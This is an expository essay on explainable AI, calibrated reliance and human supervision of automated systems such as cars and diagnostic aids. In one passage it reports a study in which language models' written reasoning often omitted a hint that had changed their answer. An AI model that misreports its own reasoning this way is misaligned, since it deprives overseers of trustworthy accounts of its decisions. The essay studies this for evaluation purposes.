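The snow gets about 72 per cent of the credit. Nothing in the calculation shows that this is a mistake. The engineer recognises the mistake only because she knows a bear on grass is still a bear. She can check whether the classifier relies on the snow by pasting the same bear onto grass, the kind of altered input the National Academies recommend. If the score drops to 0.40, she has good reason to retrain the classifier.

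### What people ask for

Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that computer scientists have mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and drew four conclusions for designers.

When people ask why something happened, their question is usually contrastive, meaning they want to know why it happened instead of something else. The unspoken alternative determines which answer is useful. For example, a doctor who expected heart failure and one who expected a healthy lung need different explanations of the same pneumonia diagnosis.

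People also expect an explanation to select one or two causes from a possibly endless number, and they choose those causes in biased ways. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, even though the truth and likelihood of an explanation matter to them. A designer in Liao and colleagues' study complained similarly about a system that reported 67 per cent confidence, saying that nobody talks like that. Lastly, explanation is social, normally happening in conversation, where the speaker adjusts to what the listener seems to know.

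Liao and colleagues first worked out which questions existing algorithms could answer and sorted them into nine kinds. They then asked 20 design practitioners at IBM which of these users raised.

| Kind of question | Example for a diagnostic aid |
|---|---|
| Input | What patients were in the training data? |
| Output | What does this score mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |
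| How | What does it generally take into account? |
| Why | Why did it say pneumonia? |
| Why not | Why did it not say heart failure? |
| What if | What would it say if the patient were older? |
| How to be that | What is the least that would have to change for it to say "healthy"? |
| How to still be this | How much could change without altering its answer? |

The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine kinds. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product. Many questions concerned what users would do next. A designer of a supply-chain tool said that users needed to know why it predicted a late delivery, because they could do nothing about bad weather but could fix some delays with a phone call. Designers also reported that users wanted to know about the training data's limitations, such as gaps and small samples, which an attribution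 for a single output would not show.

This evidence is second-hand, because the designers were reporting what users wanted. They also all worked for one company, mostly on software for analysis and decision support, and users of a car or a surgical robot might well ask other questions. The list still gives design teams a starting point. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) based a method on it, in which designers first collect users' questions and then choose techniques to match. They tried the method on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

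Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, have since extended the idea to 112 questions covering data scientists, data analysts and domain experts. They describe how explanations fail when one person hands work to another. For example, an engineer delivers a ranked list of influential variables and considers the model explained, but a road-safety manager wants to know whether the prediction would change if she acted on one of them.

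The quality of an explanation depends partly on who judges it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and colleagues, 2018) separates an explanation's *goodness* from users' *satisfaction* with it. Researchers who did not build the system can assess goodness with a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system, and only people who have used the explanation in context can report it.

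Users' sense that they understand a system is a poor guide to whether they do. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites a study by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their own understanding lower after a test of their mental model. Users of an aid seldom take such a test, so they may continue to overestimate how well they understand it.

### Transparency for operators

Operators of other machines have much the same questions as Wiener's airline pilots. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, offer designers of military robots and planning software a model for answering them. They based it on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them together and anticipates what will happen. Their model has three levels of information, which their examples of software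 for directing unmanned vehicles make clearer:

1. *What the machine is doing and intends to do.* The display draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which turns solid when the operator approves it.
2. *Why.* Each vehicle's icon is larger if it can reach the target sooner and more opaque if it has the right equipment. The operator can see at a glance why the software passed over the nearest vehicle.
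3. *What it expects to happen.* The display shows the likely outcome, the chance of success and how uncertain these are.

Each level in Endsley's account builds on the one below, but designers using the transparency model can leave a level out. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its expected result. Like Lee and See, they want appropriate trust, so a display that shows a machine is unreliable should lower that trust.

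The evidence is mixed on whether transparency burdens the operator. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe found that transparency affected awareness and performance, but not mental workload, when people supervised an automatic collision-avoidance system. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) reports that the model's displays improved performance and trust in simulations but sometimes increased workload and slowed decisions. The model specifies what information to provide, but the results evidently depend a great deal on how a designer presents it and what else the operator has to do.

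Lyons proposed an alternative in 2013. As *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) summarises it, a robot should communicate facts about itself and also what it has concluded about the person and how the two are dividing the work. The San Antonio car's monitoring software, for example, had concluded that the driver was attentive. Showing drivers this conclusion would let them notice when it was wrong, though it could also teach them how few glances it takes to be classed as attentive.

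Displays of what a car has detected have a related weakness. A driver can use the screen to tell that the car has missed a stopped Honda only if he also looks at the road, and if he is looking at the road, he hardly needs the screen. If the San Antonio driver's central display had also shown the vehicles the car had detected, and the Honda was not among them, the empty lane on the screen might have reassured him.

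### Plausible but unfaithful explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces the person who reads it. The most serious objection to explaining learned systems is that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If a classifier used the snow in a photo to identify a bear, but a heat map centred on the bear's face, most engineers would be satisfied and stop looking for the fault, leaving them worse off than if they had no explanation.

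The explanation method itself can make an explanation unfaithful. Suppose a fracture detector scores an X-ray 0.9 if it finds either of two signs and 0.1 if it finds neither. When both signs are present, covering either one leaves the score at 0.9, so a method that covers one sign at a time gives neither any credit, even though the score depends only on those two signs. Shapley values give each sign 0.4. But they can also mislead, because an image with a grey rectangle over part of it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the detector's response to it may reveal little about how it handles ordinary images.

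In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned. Some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps, apparently because the maps mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. A viewer would have found the maps convincing with either network.

Miller found that people like short explanations that pick out one or two causes, but a faithful account of a large network might involve thousands of small influences. One of the IBM designers made a clinical tool present its evidence as a doctor would, by finding a paper, matching it to the patient and quoting the passage about the treatment. The designer felt that the black box then "kind of disappears". This is reassuring if the software really does search papers and match them to patients, but the same presentation would be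 just as appealing if the underlying computation were unrelated.

One reply is to use models that people can read directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. A risk score that gives two points for age over 70 and three for low blood pressure needs no separate explanation, since the doctor can add up the points. Rudin also holds that simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones on tables of meaningful data, such as medical records.

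That reply works less well for cameras. Nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises a car in a million pixels. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that an explanation that approximates a complex model both broadly and accurately tends to be complex itself. SafeTRANS asks what anyone would gain from an explanation as complicated as the model. Engineers can still keep the decision rules readable and confine the neural network to perception. A rule such as "brake if a vehicle is ahead" is then clear, but the network decides whether a vehicle is ahead, and how it does so remains as obscure as before.

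Another reply is to test explanations for faithfulness, which requires no users. An engineer can cover the part of the picture that the explanation credits most and check whether the score falls further than when she covers another part. In the bear example, covering that part lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.60, while covering the animal lowers it to 0.80. She can randomize the network's weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did, and reject any explanation method whose output barely changes. She can also test stability by making tiny edits to the picture that don't affect the score and checking whether the explanation stays the same. These tests can expose a bad method, but passing them is weaker evidence that a method is good, because the covering test has the same problem with grey rectangles. SafeTRANS still listed how to measure faithfulness as an open research question.

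Large language models make plausible explanations very easy to produce. They can answer follow-up questions and adjust to the listener, much as Miller's findings suggest explainers should. Paterakis and colleagues want to use them to translate technical results for each kind of user. The translation can be wrong even when the underlying attribution is sound, so someone has to check the wording against the attribution.

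When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is more model output. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how far such explanations can be trusted. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models had replaced both by 2026, so these percentages are out of date. The test is easy to repeat, and a hospital that planned to rely on a language model's stated reasons would need results for the version it was using.

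## Whether explanations and stated confidence improve people's decisions

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it changes what the person does with the system's answer. In experiments, explanations often persuade people to accept more of the system's answers, both right and wrong. Many researchers who have tested explanations and confidence scores doubt that they help users catch more errors. Designers usually expect them to, for example by prompting a doctor who sees weak reasons or a score of 55 per cent to look again.

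If explanations help people catch a system's errors, people should accept fewer of its wrong answers and at least as many of its right ones. If explanations only persuade, people should accept more of both. Researchers can't tell which is happening from people's overall accuracy alone, because persuasion also raises accuracy whenever the system is more accurate than its user.

In some of the early studies that made explanations look useful, people helped by a model were less accurate than the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) lists one in which people looked for fake reviews. They were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's help and explanations. The model alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

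### Confidence scores and shared errors

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used a task on which people could perform closer to the model's level. Seventy-two online volunteers used eight facts, such as age and occupation, to guess whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they answered first, then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of the volunteers also saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

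When people saw the model's confidence score, they took its answer more often if confidence was above 80 per cent, whereas without the score they took it about equally often at all confidence levels. This difference in pattern was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but seeing the score did not improve people's final accuracy.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for the volunteers and the model. The volunteers were right 65 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent. On average, the volunteers did worse than the model at every level of confidence, so even someone who used the confidence score perfectly would have gained nothing by relying on their own judgement instead.

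A person and a machine gain less from combining their judgments when they make the same errors. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic aid each get 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 40 cases, so someone who always picked the right answer when either gave it would get about 960 right. If they err on the same 200 cases, no way of choosing between their answers gets more than 800 right.

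People are also least likely to check an error when the software has made the same one. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a clinician who treats people with HIV described opening the software's explanation when its risk estimate differed from their own, but seeing little reason to open it when the two agreed.

A confidence score can also mislead if it does not match how often the answers are right. Zhang and colleagues checked their model's scores and found that they did match. Bansal and colleagues found that their neural network's raw scores were poorly calibrated, a common problem, and corrected them with labelled examples before showing them to anyone. Such a correction may stop working after a distribution shift, so a hospital that changed its scanner would need newly labelled scans to check the scores again.

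In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each, asking them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten. One group of 20, who saw the AI's probability for every option, scored 60.5 per cent.

The researchers then calculated that a simple rule would have scored 69.5 per cent on the same group's answers. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities are far apart, and otherwise keeps the person's. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, 95 per cent compared with 75.8 per cent when people decided, although slightly fewer of its wrong answers would have been corrected. The rule has not been tested on new participants, but the result suggests that confidence may be more useful for choosing between the AI's answer and the person's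 than as a number for people to interpret.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display that already showed the model's confidence. Online workers judged whether beer reviews were positive, did the same for book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. The model was roughly as accurate as unaided people, at 84 per cent on the reviews and 65 per cent on the LSAT questions. On the reviews, workers could earn an extra bonus only if they were more accurate than the model.

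Workers who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89 per cent on the beer reviews, better than the model or people alone. Those who also saw the words that led to the answer highlighted scored 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

The averages combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the model's chosen answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, as the persuasion view predicts. On the book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5 per cent when the model was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be careful.

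The researchers also tried showing people arguments for the model's second choice whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Few workers seem to have used the explanations to check the model. The researchers coded a sample of comments, in which 138 people mentioned using the explanations, 29 of them to skim the text faster. Only 17 described using them to test the model's reasoning.

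Ignoring an explanation can be sensible if checking it takes more effort than it is likely to save. A highlighted phrase in a review shows what influenced the model, but a reader still has to read the rest to learn whether the phrase is misleading. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its answers get harder to verify.

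An explanation makes a decision aid's advice easier to check when it points to something the user can judge quickly. If an aid attributes a patient's irregular heartbeat to low potassium, the doctor can look up the blood test. A heat map over one lung shows her where to look, but she still has to read the X-ray. The map will highlight a harmless shadow misclassified as pneumonia just as it would highlight a real infection.

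In a small experiment by Cohen and colleagues, seeing an AI's answer made people more accurate, but then seeing an explanation only made them more confident. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the answer and rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

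Explanations from a language model worked well on LSAT questions. Eighty people in four groups answered ten questions each, and the AI was right on six of the ten.

| What people saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
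| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and scored above the AI's own 60 per cent, which is the result supporters of explanation hope for. A written argument may suit the LSAT because the reader can compare each step with the question, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to match to the picture. The form of the explanation also matters. The expert explanations, taken from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, were at most two sentences long, and readers found them less clear than the language model's.

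The evidence is still thin. Each group had 20 people, who each saw only four wrong answers, so the improvement is from 22 corrections out of 80 to 38. The paper also reports identical test statistics for corrections and for final scores, which suggests a reporting error in one of them. Even with the best display, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

### Making people decide first

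If people skip explanations because thinking takes effort, a designer could make them think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online volunteers, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some volunteers saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

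These delays and extra steps reduced over-reliance. When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, volunteers who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the others (d = 0.36, a fairly small effect). The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But volunteers who worked without any AI found it in 49 per cent of the same meals, so wrong advice still made decisions much less accurate, even with the delays and extra steps.

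Accuracy over all the meals was about the same with the two approaches, at 56 and 57 per cent. Catching more of the AI's errors should have added almost five percentage points, but the published averages imply that people lost about as much on the meals where the AI was right. Accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent, though this calculation is approximate because the averages are statistically adjusted. The volunteers had apparently become more sceptical in general as well as better at spotting errors.

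Making people decide before they see an aid's answer can lead them to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and this trade-off gets worse as the aid's errors get rarer. Suppose the method cuts the acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points. If the aid errs in one case in four, this prevents up to 40 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If it errs in one case in 100, this prevents fewer than two, so rejecting two more right answers would cancel the benefit. The method could still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a needless correction.

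People also have to be willing to use the display. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the displays they liked and trusted least. The benefits were clearest for people who enjoy hard thinking, and a hospital cannot assume that all its staff will want to think hard at the end of a night shift.

### Learning a system's limits

A designer can instead describe the system's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK who had no medical training. Each person rated an AI's answers on 15 pictures of skin marks. Every picture came with a melanoma score, a heat map, and a reliability score based on how well the picture fitted the training data. Five groups received different introductions, one of which warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change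 the AI's answer.

The warning had a modest and uneven effect. The researchers compared people who received it with people who had seen no examples. The two groups differed in how closely their ratings of single answers matched the AI's performance, but only on three or four of the six performance measures. Their general trust in the system did not differ once the researchers controlled for prior attitudes.

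The set of pictures people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. It explained about 31 per cent of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the answers and the AI's performance, while the introduction explained about 3 per cent. The researchers concluded that people had noticed how good the answers were. However, part of the 31 per cent is built into the measure, because most of the performance benchmarks changed with the set of pictures. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

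People's judgements did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them the true diagnoses. They rated the AI's answers without deciding what to do about them, so the study cannot show whether a warning reduces over-reliance.

Operators often find out when a system was wrong, because they have to correct it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied how finding and correcting errors affects people's opinion of a system. In one experiment, 107 online workers reviewed software that drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes. The software was right 80 per cent of the time in all three rounds, but people thought it was less accurate in the last round than in the first.

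Participants who redrew boxes were more likely to think the software had got worse. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that giving such feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In this experiment neither difference was statistically significant, although the difference in perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050).

When Honeycutt and colleagues switched to software that sorted textbook passages by subject, people thought it was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. Giving feedback, which here meant choosing the words that best indicated the subject, had no effect on trust. The researchers suggest that correcting a plain mistake makes errors memorable, while giving an opinion does not. But the tasks also differed in other ways, such as using text instead of pictures. Whatever the reason for the difference, people still misjudged the trend after seeing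 dozens of right and wrong answers.

### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

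Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Explanations could still matter in individual tasks, since the average would also be near zero if they helped in some and misled people in others.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. With its help, people's scores rose from 55 to 69 per cent on fake hotel reviews and from 81 to 90 per cent on pictures of birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

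The same team updated the comparison for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

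This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That fits both views of explanations, because people who accept everything a stronger AI proposes will also do much better than they would alone. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the team treats the finding as a lead for future experiments. Dividing the task between the person and the AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, which fits the rule that Cohen and colleagues tried on their puzzles.

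### From volunteers to trained operators

Much of the evidence on explanations comes from online volunteers working for small bonuses. Trained operators may know things the system does not, as the people who recognised birds evidently did. *AutoAnalysis* found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants, so results from volunteers could make the displays look worse than they are.

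Clinicians nevertheless show much the same pattern. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Their responses to the model's advice depended heavily on whether the advice included a supporting citation.

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
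| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician resists the advice | 92% | 35% |

Physicians gave up a right answer for bad advice 65 per cent of the time when the advice came with a citation, and 8 per cent of the time when it did not. This comparison does not prove that the citations caused the difference, because the model may have found citations more easily for some kinds of question. Still, despite their training and having already answered without help, the physicians accepted both good and bad advice more often when it came with a citation.

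In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), clinicians chose antidepressants based on patient descriptions. They made the best choice 35.7 per cent of the time without advice, but 26.2 per cent with wrong advice that listed the patient features behind it (d = 0.28). When the advice was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues also found that biased AI advice reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

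Two other results are harder to interpret. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested arrows that marked the area behind a diagnosis. The title reports a benefit from correct advice, which both sides would predict. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5 per cent of the time when their decision aid was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong advice may have misled them, but the aid may also have failed on children who were hard for anyone to diagnose.

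Expertise can also make people reject an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), showing clinicians the variables behind a suggested prescription did not make them follow it more often than showing the suggestion alone. Some commented that the variables made no physiological sense. These clinicians may have spotted a faulty model, or dismissed a real pattern that medical researchers have yet to explain.

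Even trained professionals who use AI may do no better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, using AI for either a first or a second opinion improved diagnosis over conventional resources, but neither approach reliably beat the AI. Experience does help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice affected experienced radiologists less, but still affected them.

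Laboratory tasks also leave out part of an operator's job. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent depending on the operator. An experiment that gives everyone the same stored images cannot measure this variation.

These experiments differ from driving most in how much time people had. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds over each review and a minute over each LSAT question. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment was more than twice as long as the Honda was in view in San Antonio. None of these experiments tested a driver in traffic, who would probably not have time to read an argument or record a first decision.

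Pilots have more time, and they can start thinking before a problem arises. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared software that recommends an option with software that continuously supports pilots' own reasoning. Continuous support appeared to reduce over-reliance on recommendations, and combining the two led to faster decisions. Continuous support has a similar aim to requiring people to make a first decision themselves, but pilots don't have to stop to answer a question. It worked less well when the change from normal flight to an emergency disrupted their reasoning. Pilots mainly valued the software for quickly summarizing a lot of information, and worried that an intrusive system would take too much of the decision from them.

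### An experiment that could settle it

A good test would involve trained people making real decisions with a system that is rarely wrong. A cancer screening programme in which a second doctor independently reads every scan would be suitable, because the second reading would protect patients while researchers varied what the first doctor saw. The researchers could randomly assign doctors to see the system's answer alone, the answer with its confidence, the answer with an explanation, or the answer only after recording their own. Biopsies and later check-ups would show who had been right, so the researchers would not have to plant errors.

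For each group, the researchers would count how many right and wrong answers the doctors accepted. They would also need to know what the doctors decided after rejecting an answer, because a doctor who rejects bad advice may still be wrong. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 difficult cases.

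*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, to catch cases where the clinician changes a right decision to a wrong one. But asking every doctor for a first decision would make all four groups decide first, when only one group is meant to. The sepsis experiment measured unaided skill without this problem by withholding the advice on one randomly chosen case per physician. A screening trial could do the same on a small share of scans.

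The main obstacle, as in any count of over-reliance, is that errors are rare. Researchers would need about 150 wrong answers from the aid in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, as in the meal experiment. If the aid errs on one scan in 100, each group would need 15,000 scans, and somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. A large screening programme could supply that many.

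For cars and aircraft, researchers would have to use simulators and introduce the errors deliberately. To keep the errors rare, each driver or pilot should encounter only one, after hours in which the system worked properly. That would take about 150 trained people per group, and a simulator can't reproduce the fear of a real crash.

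## Whether a person can supervise an automated system and take over in time

When an automated car makes an error after hours of driving without one, the driver has to notice it, decide what to do and act, often within seconds. Every Level 2 car depends on drivers being able to do this, as does any other automated system that relies on a person to watch for errors.

Designers and regulators who keep a human supervisor argue that people can handle cases the machine cannot. A driver who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows not to hit it, while a learned component may fail on anything its training data left out. The most encouraging record comes from aviation. *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System*, by Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, reports that fatal accidents in commercial aviation fell by nearly 80 per cent over 20 years, while pilots were supervising highly automated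 aircraft. Collision-avoidance systems and automatic terrain warnings probably account for some of that fall. Prinzel and colleagues, most of whom work at NASA, expect human decision-makers to remain in charge of safety as autonomy increases.

Critics reply that people become less able to supervise a machine as it improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in a paper about industrial plants, and most later criticism builds on it.

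### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge traces the problem to designers who see operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it isn't working. Bainbridge gives five reasons why someone who mostly monitors will do these jobs badly.

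*Skills fade without use.* An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. An expert who has only been watching may perform like the beginner, and he takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for such losses in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew by hand fairly well but had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

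*Operators' knowledge of the process also fades, and new operators may never acquire it.* Bainbridge held that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first supervisors of an automated plant are often its former manual operators, so the plant relies on skills that their successors will not have.

*A supervisor lacks an up-to-date picture of the process.* Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once cannot prepare this way and has very little information to act on.

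In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, volunteers watched a clock hand for rare double jumps and soon began to miss them. Bainbridge concluded that even highly motivated people can watch a display on which little happens for only about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, but this leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails.

*People cannot check decisions that the computer makes better than they do.* If a plant installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The supervisor can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

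The last reason applies to some learned systems more than others. A driver who looks up can often recognise a stopped car more reliably than the software can, and he can tell that his own car should be braking without following the software's calculations. A doctor does not have this advantage over a diagnostic aid that is more accurate than she is.

Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone in continuous control could do. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. She also warns that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can control the process. She wants automatic systems to "fail obviously", but learned components often fail without obvious signs.

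### When a better machine makes the pair less safe

Even if all five reasons are right, they show only that the person gets worse at supervising, and the person and machine together may still get safer. If the machine makes *f* dangerous errors per million miles and the driver fails to correct a share *m* of them, the pair has *f* × *m* crashes per million miles. The following figures are invented.

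| Version of the car | Dangerous errors per million miles | Share the driver fails to correct | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Improved | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Much improved | 2 | 100% | 2 |

The improved car makes a tenth as many errors as the early one, but its driver crashes slightly more often because he misses a share of them twelve times as large. That share cannot rise above 100 per cent, so any car with fewer than five dangerous errors per million miles is safer than the early car with its alert driver, even with nobody watching. Bainbridge's argument matters most for machines reliable enough that people stop watching but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. The two camps disagree about how fast the share of missed errors (*m*) rises as the error rate (*f*) falls, which researchers can measure.

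### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when supervision fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame, even with little control over what happened. She compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. In one of her cases, Three Mile Island, early accounts blamed the operators although their instruments had misled them.

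Elish argues that people blame the nearest human more than that person's control over events justifies. This can be true even when the operator is partly at fault. If she is right, a company that keeps a supervisor for safety also gains someone to blame, and has less reason to find out whether the supervisor can do the job.

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, traces the same problem to the stage when engineers write a system's requirements. If they overestimate what a learned component can do, they leave what she calls a "latent functionality gap", a task that nobody has planned for. When the component meets data unlike its training data, the task falls to a person who may never have had the time or means to do it, unlike Bainbridge's operator, who has lost an ability he once had.

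Cummings wants engineers to work out where a component is likely to fail before they decide what people will do. She then wants them to list the new tasks this creates and consider how time pressure will affect the decisions those tasks require. She also calls for further tests with people after every meaningful change to the software, but concedes that researchers still have to define "meaningful".

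### What a few seconds mean on the road

At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), a driver who takes three seconds to take over travels 90 metres before he acts. If he then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, he needs another 64 metres to stop. In general, the distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the takeover time and *a* the braking rate.

| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Distance to a complete stop |
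|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 154 m |
| 6 seconds | 180 m | 244 m |
| 10 seconds | 300 m | 364 m |

A car that prompts its driver to take over has to recognise the danger from at least that far away. In San Antonio, the Honda was in view for almost 400 metres. If the car had recognised it as soon as it came into view, an immediate warning would have given the driver about nine seconds to start braking.

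*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people take over. Average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, when they had no handheld device or visual task, and when the request came by sound or vibration instead of only on a screen. Age had no consistent effect.

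The average takeover times are less reassuring than they look, because Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more in groups with longer averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), discussing the study's limits in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions come from unusually slow drivers, whom an average conceals. If takeover times averaged three seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in 23 would need more than six seconds.

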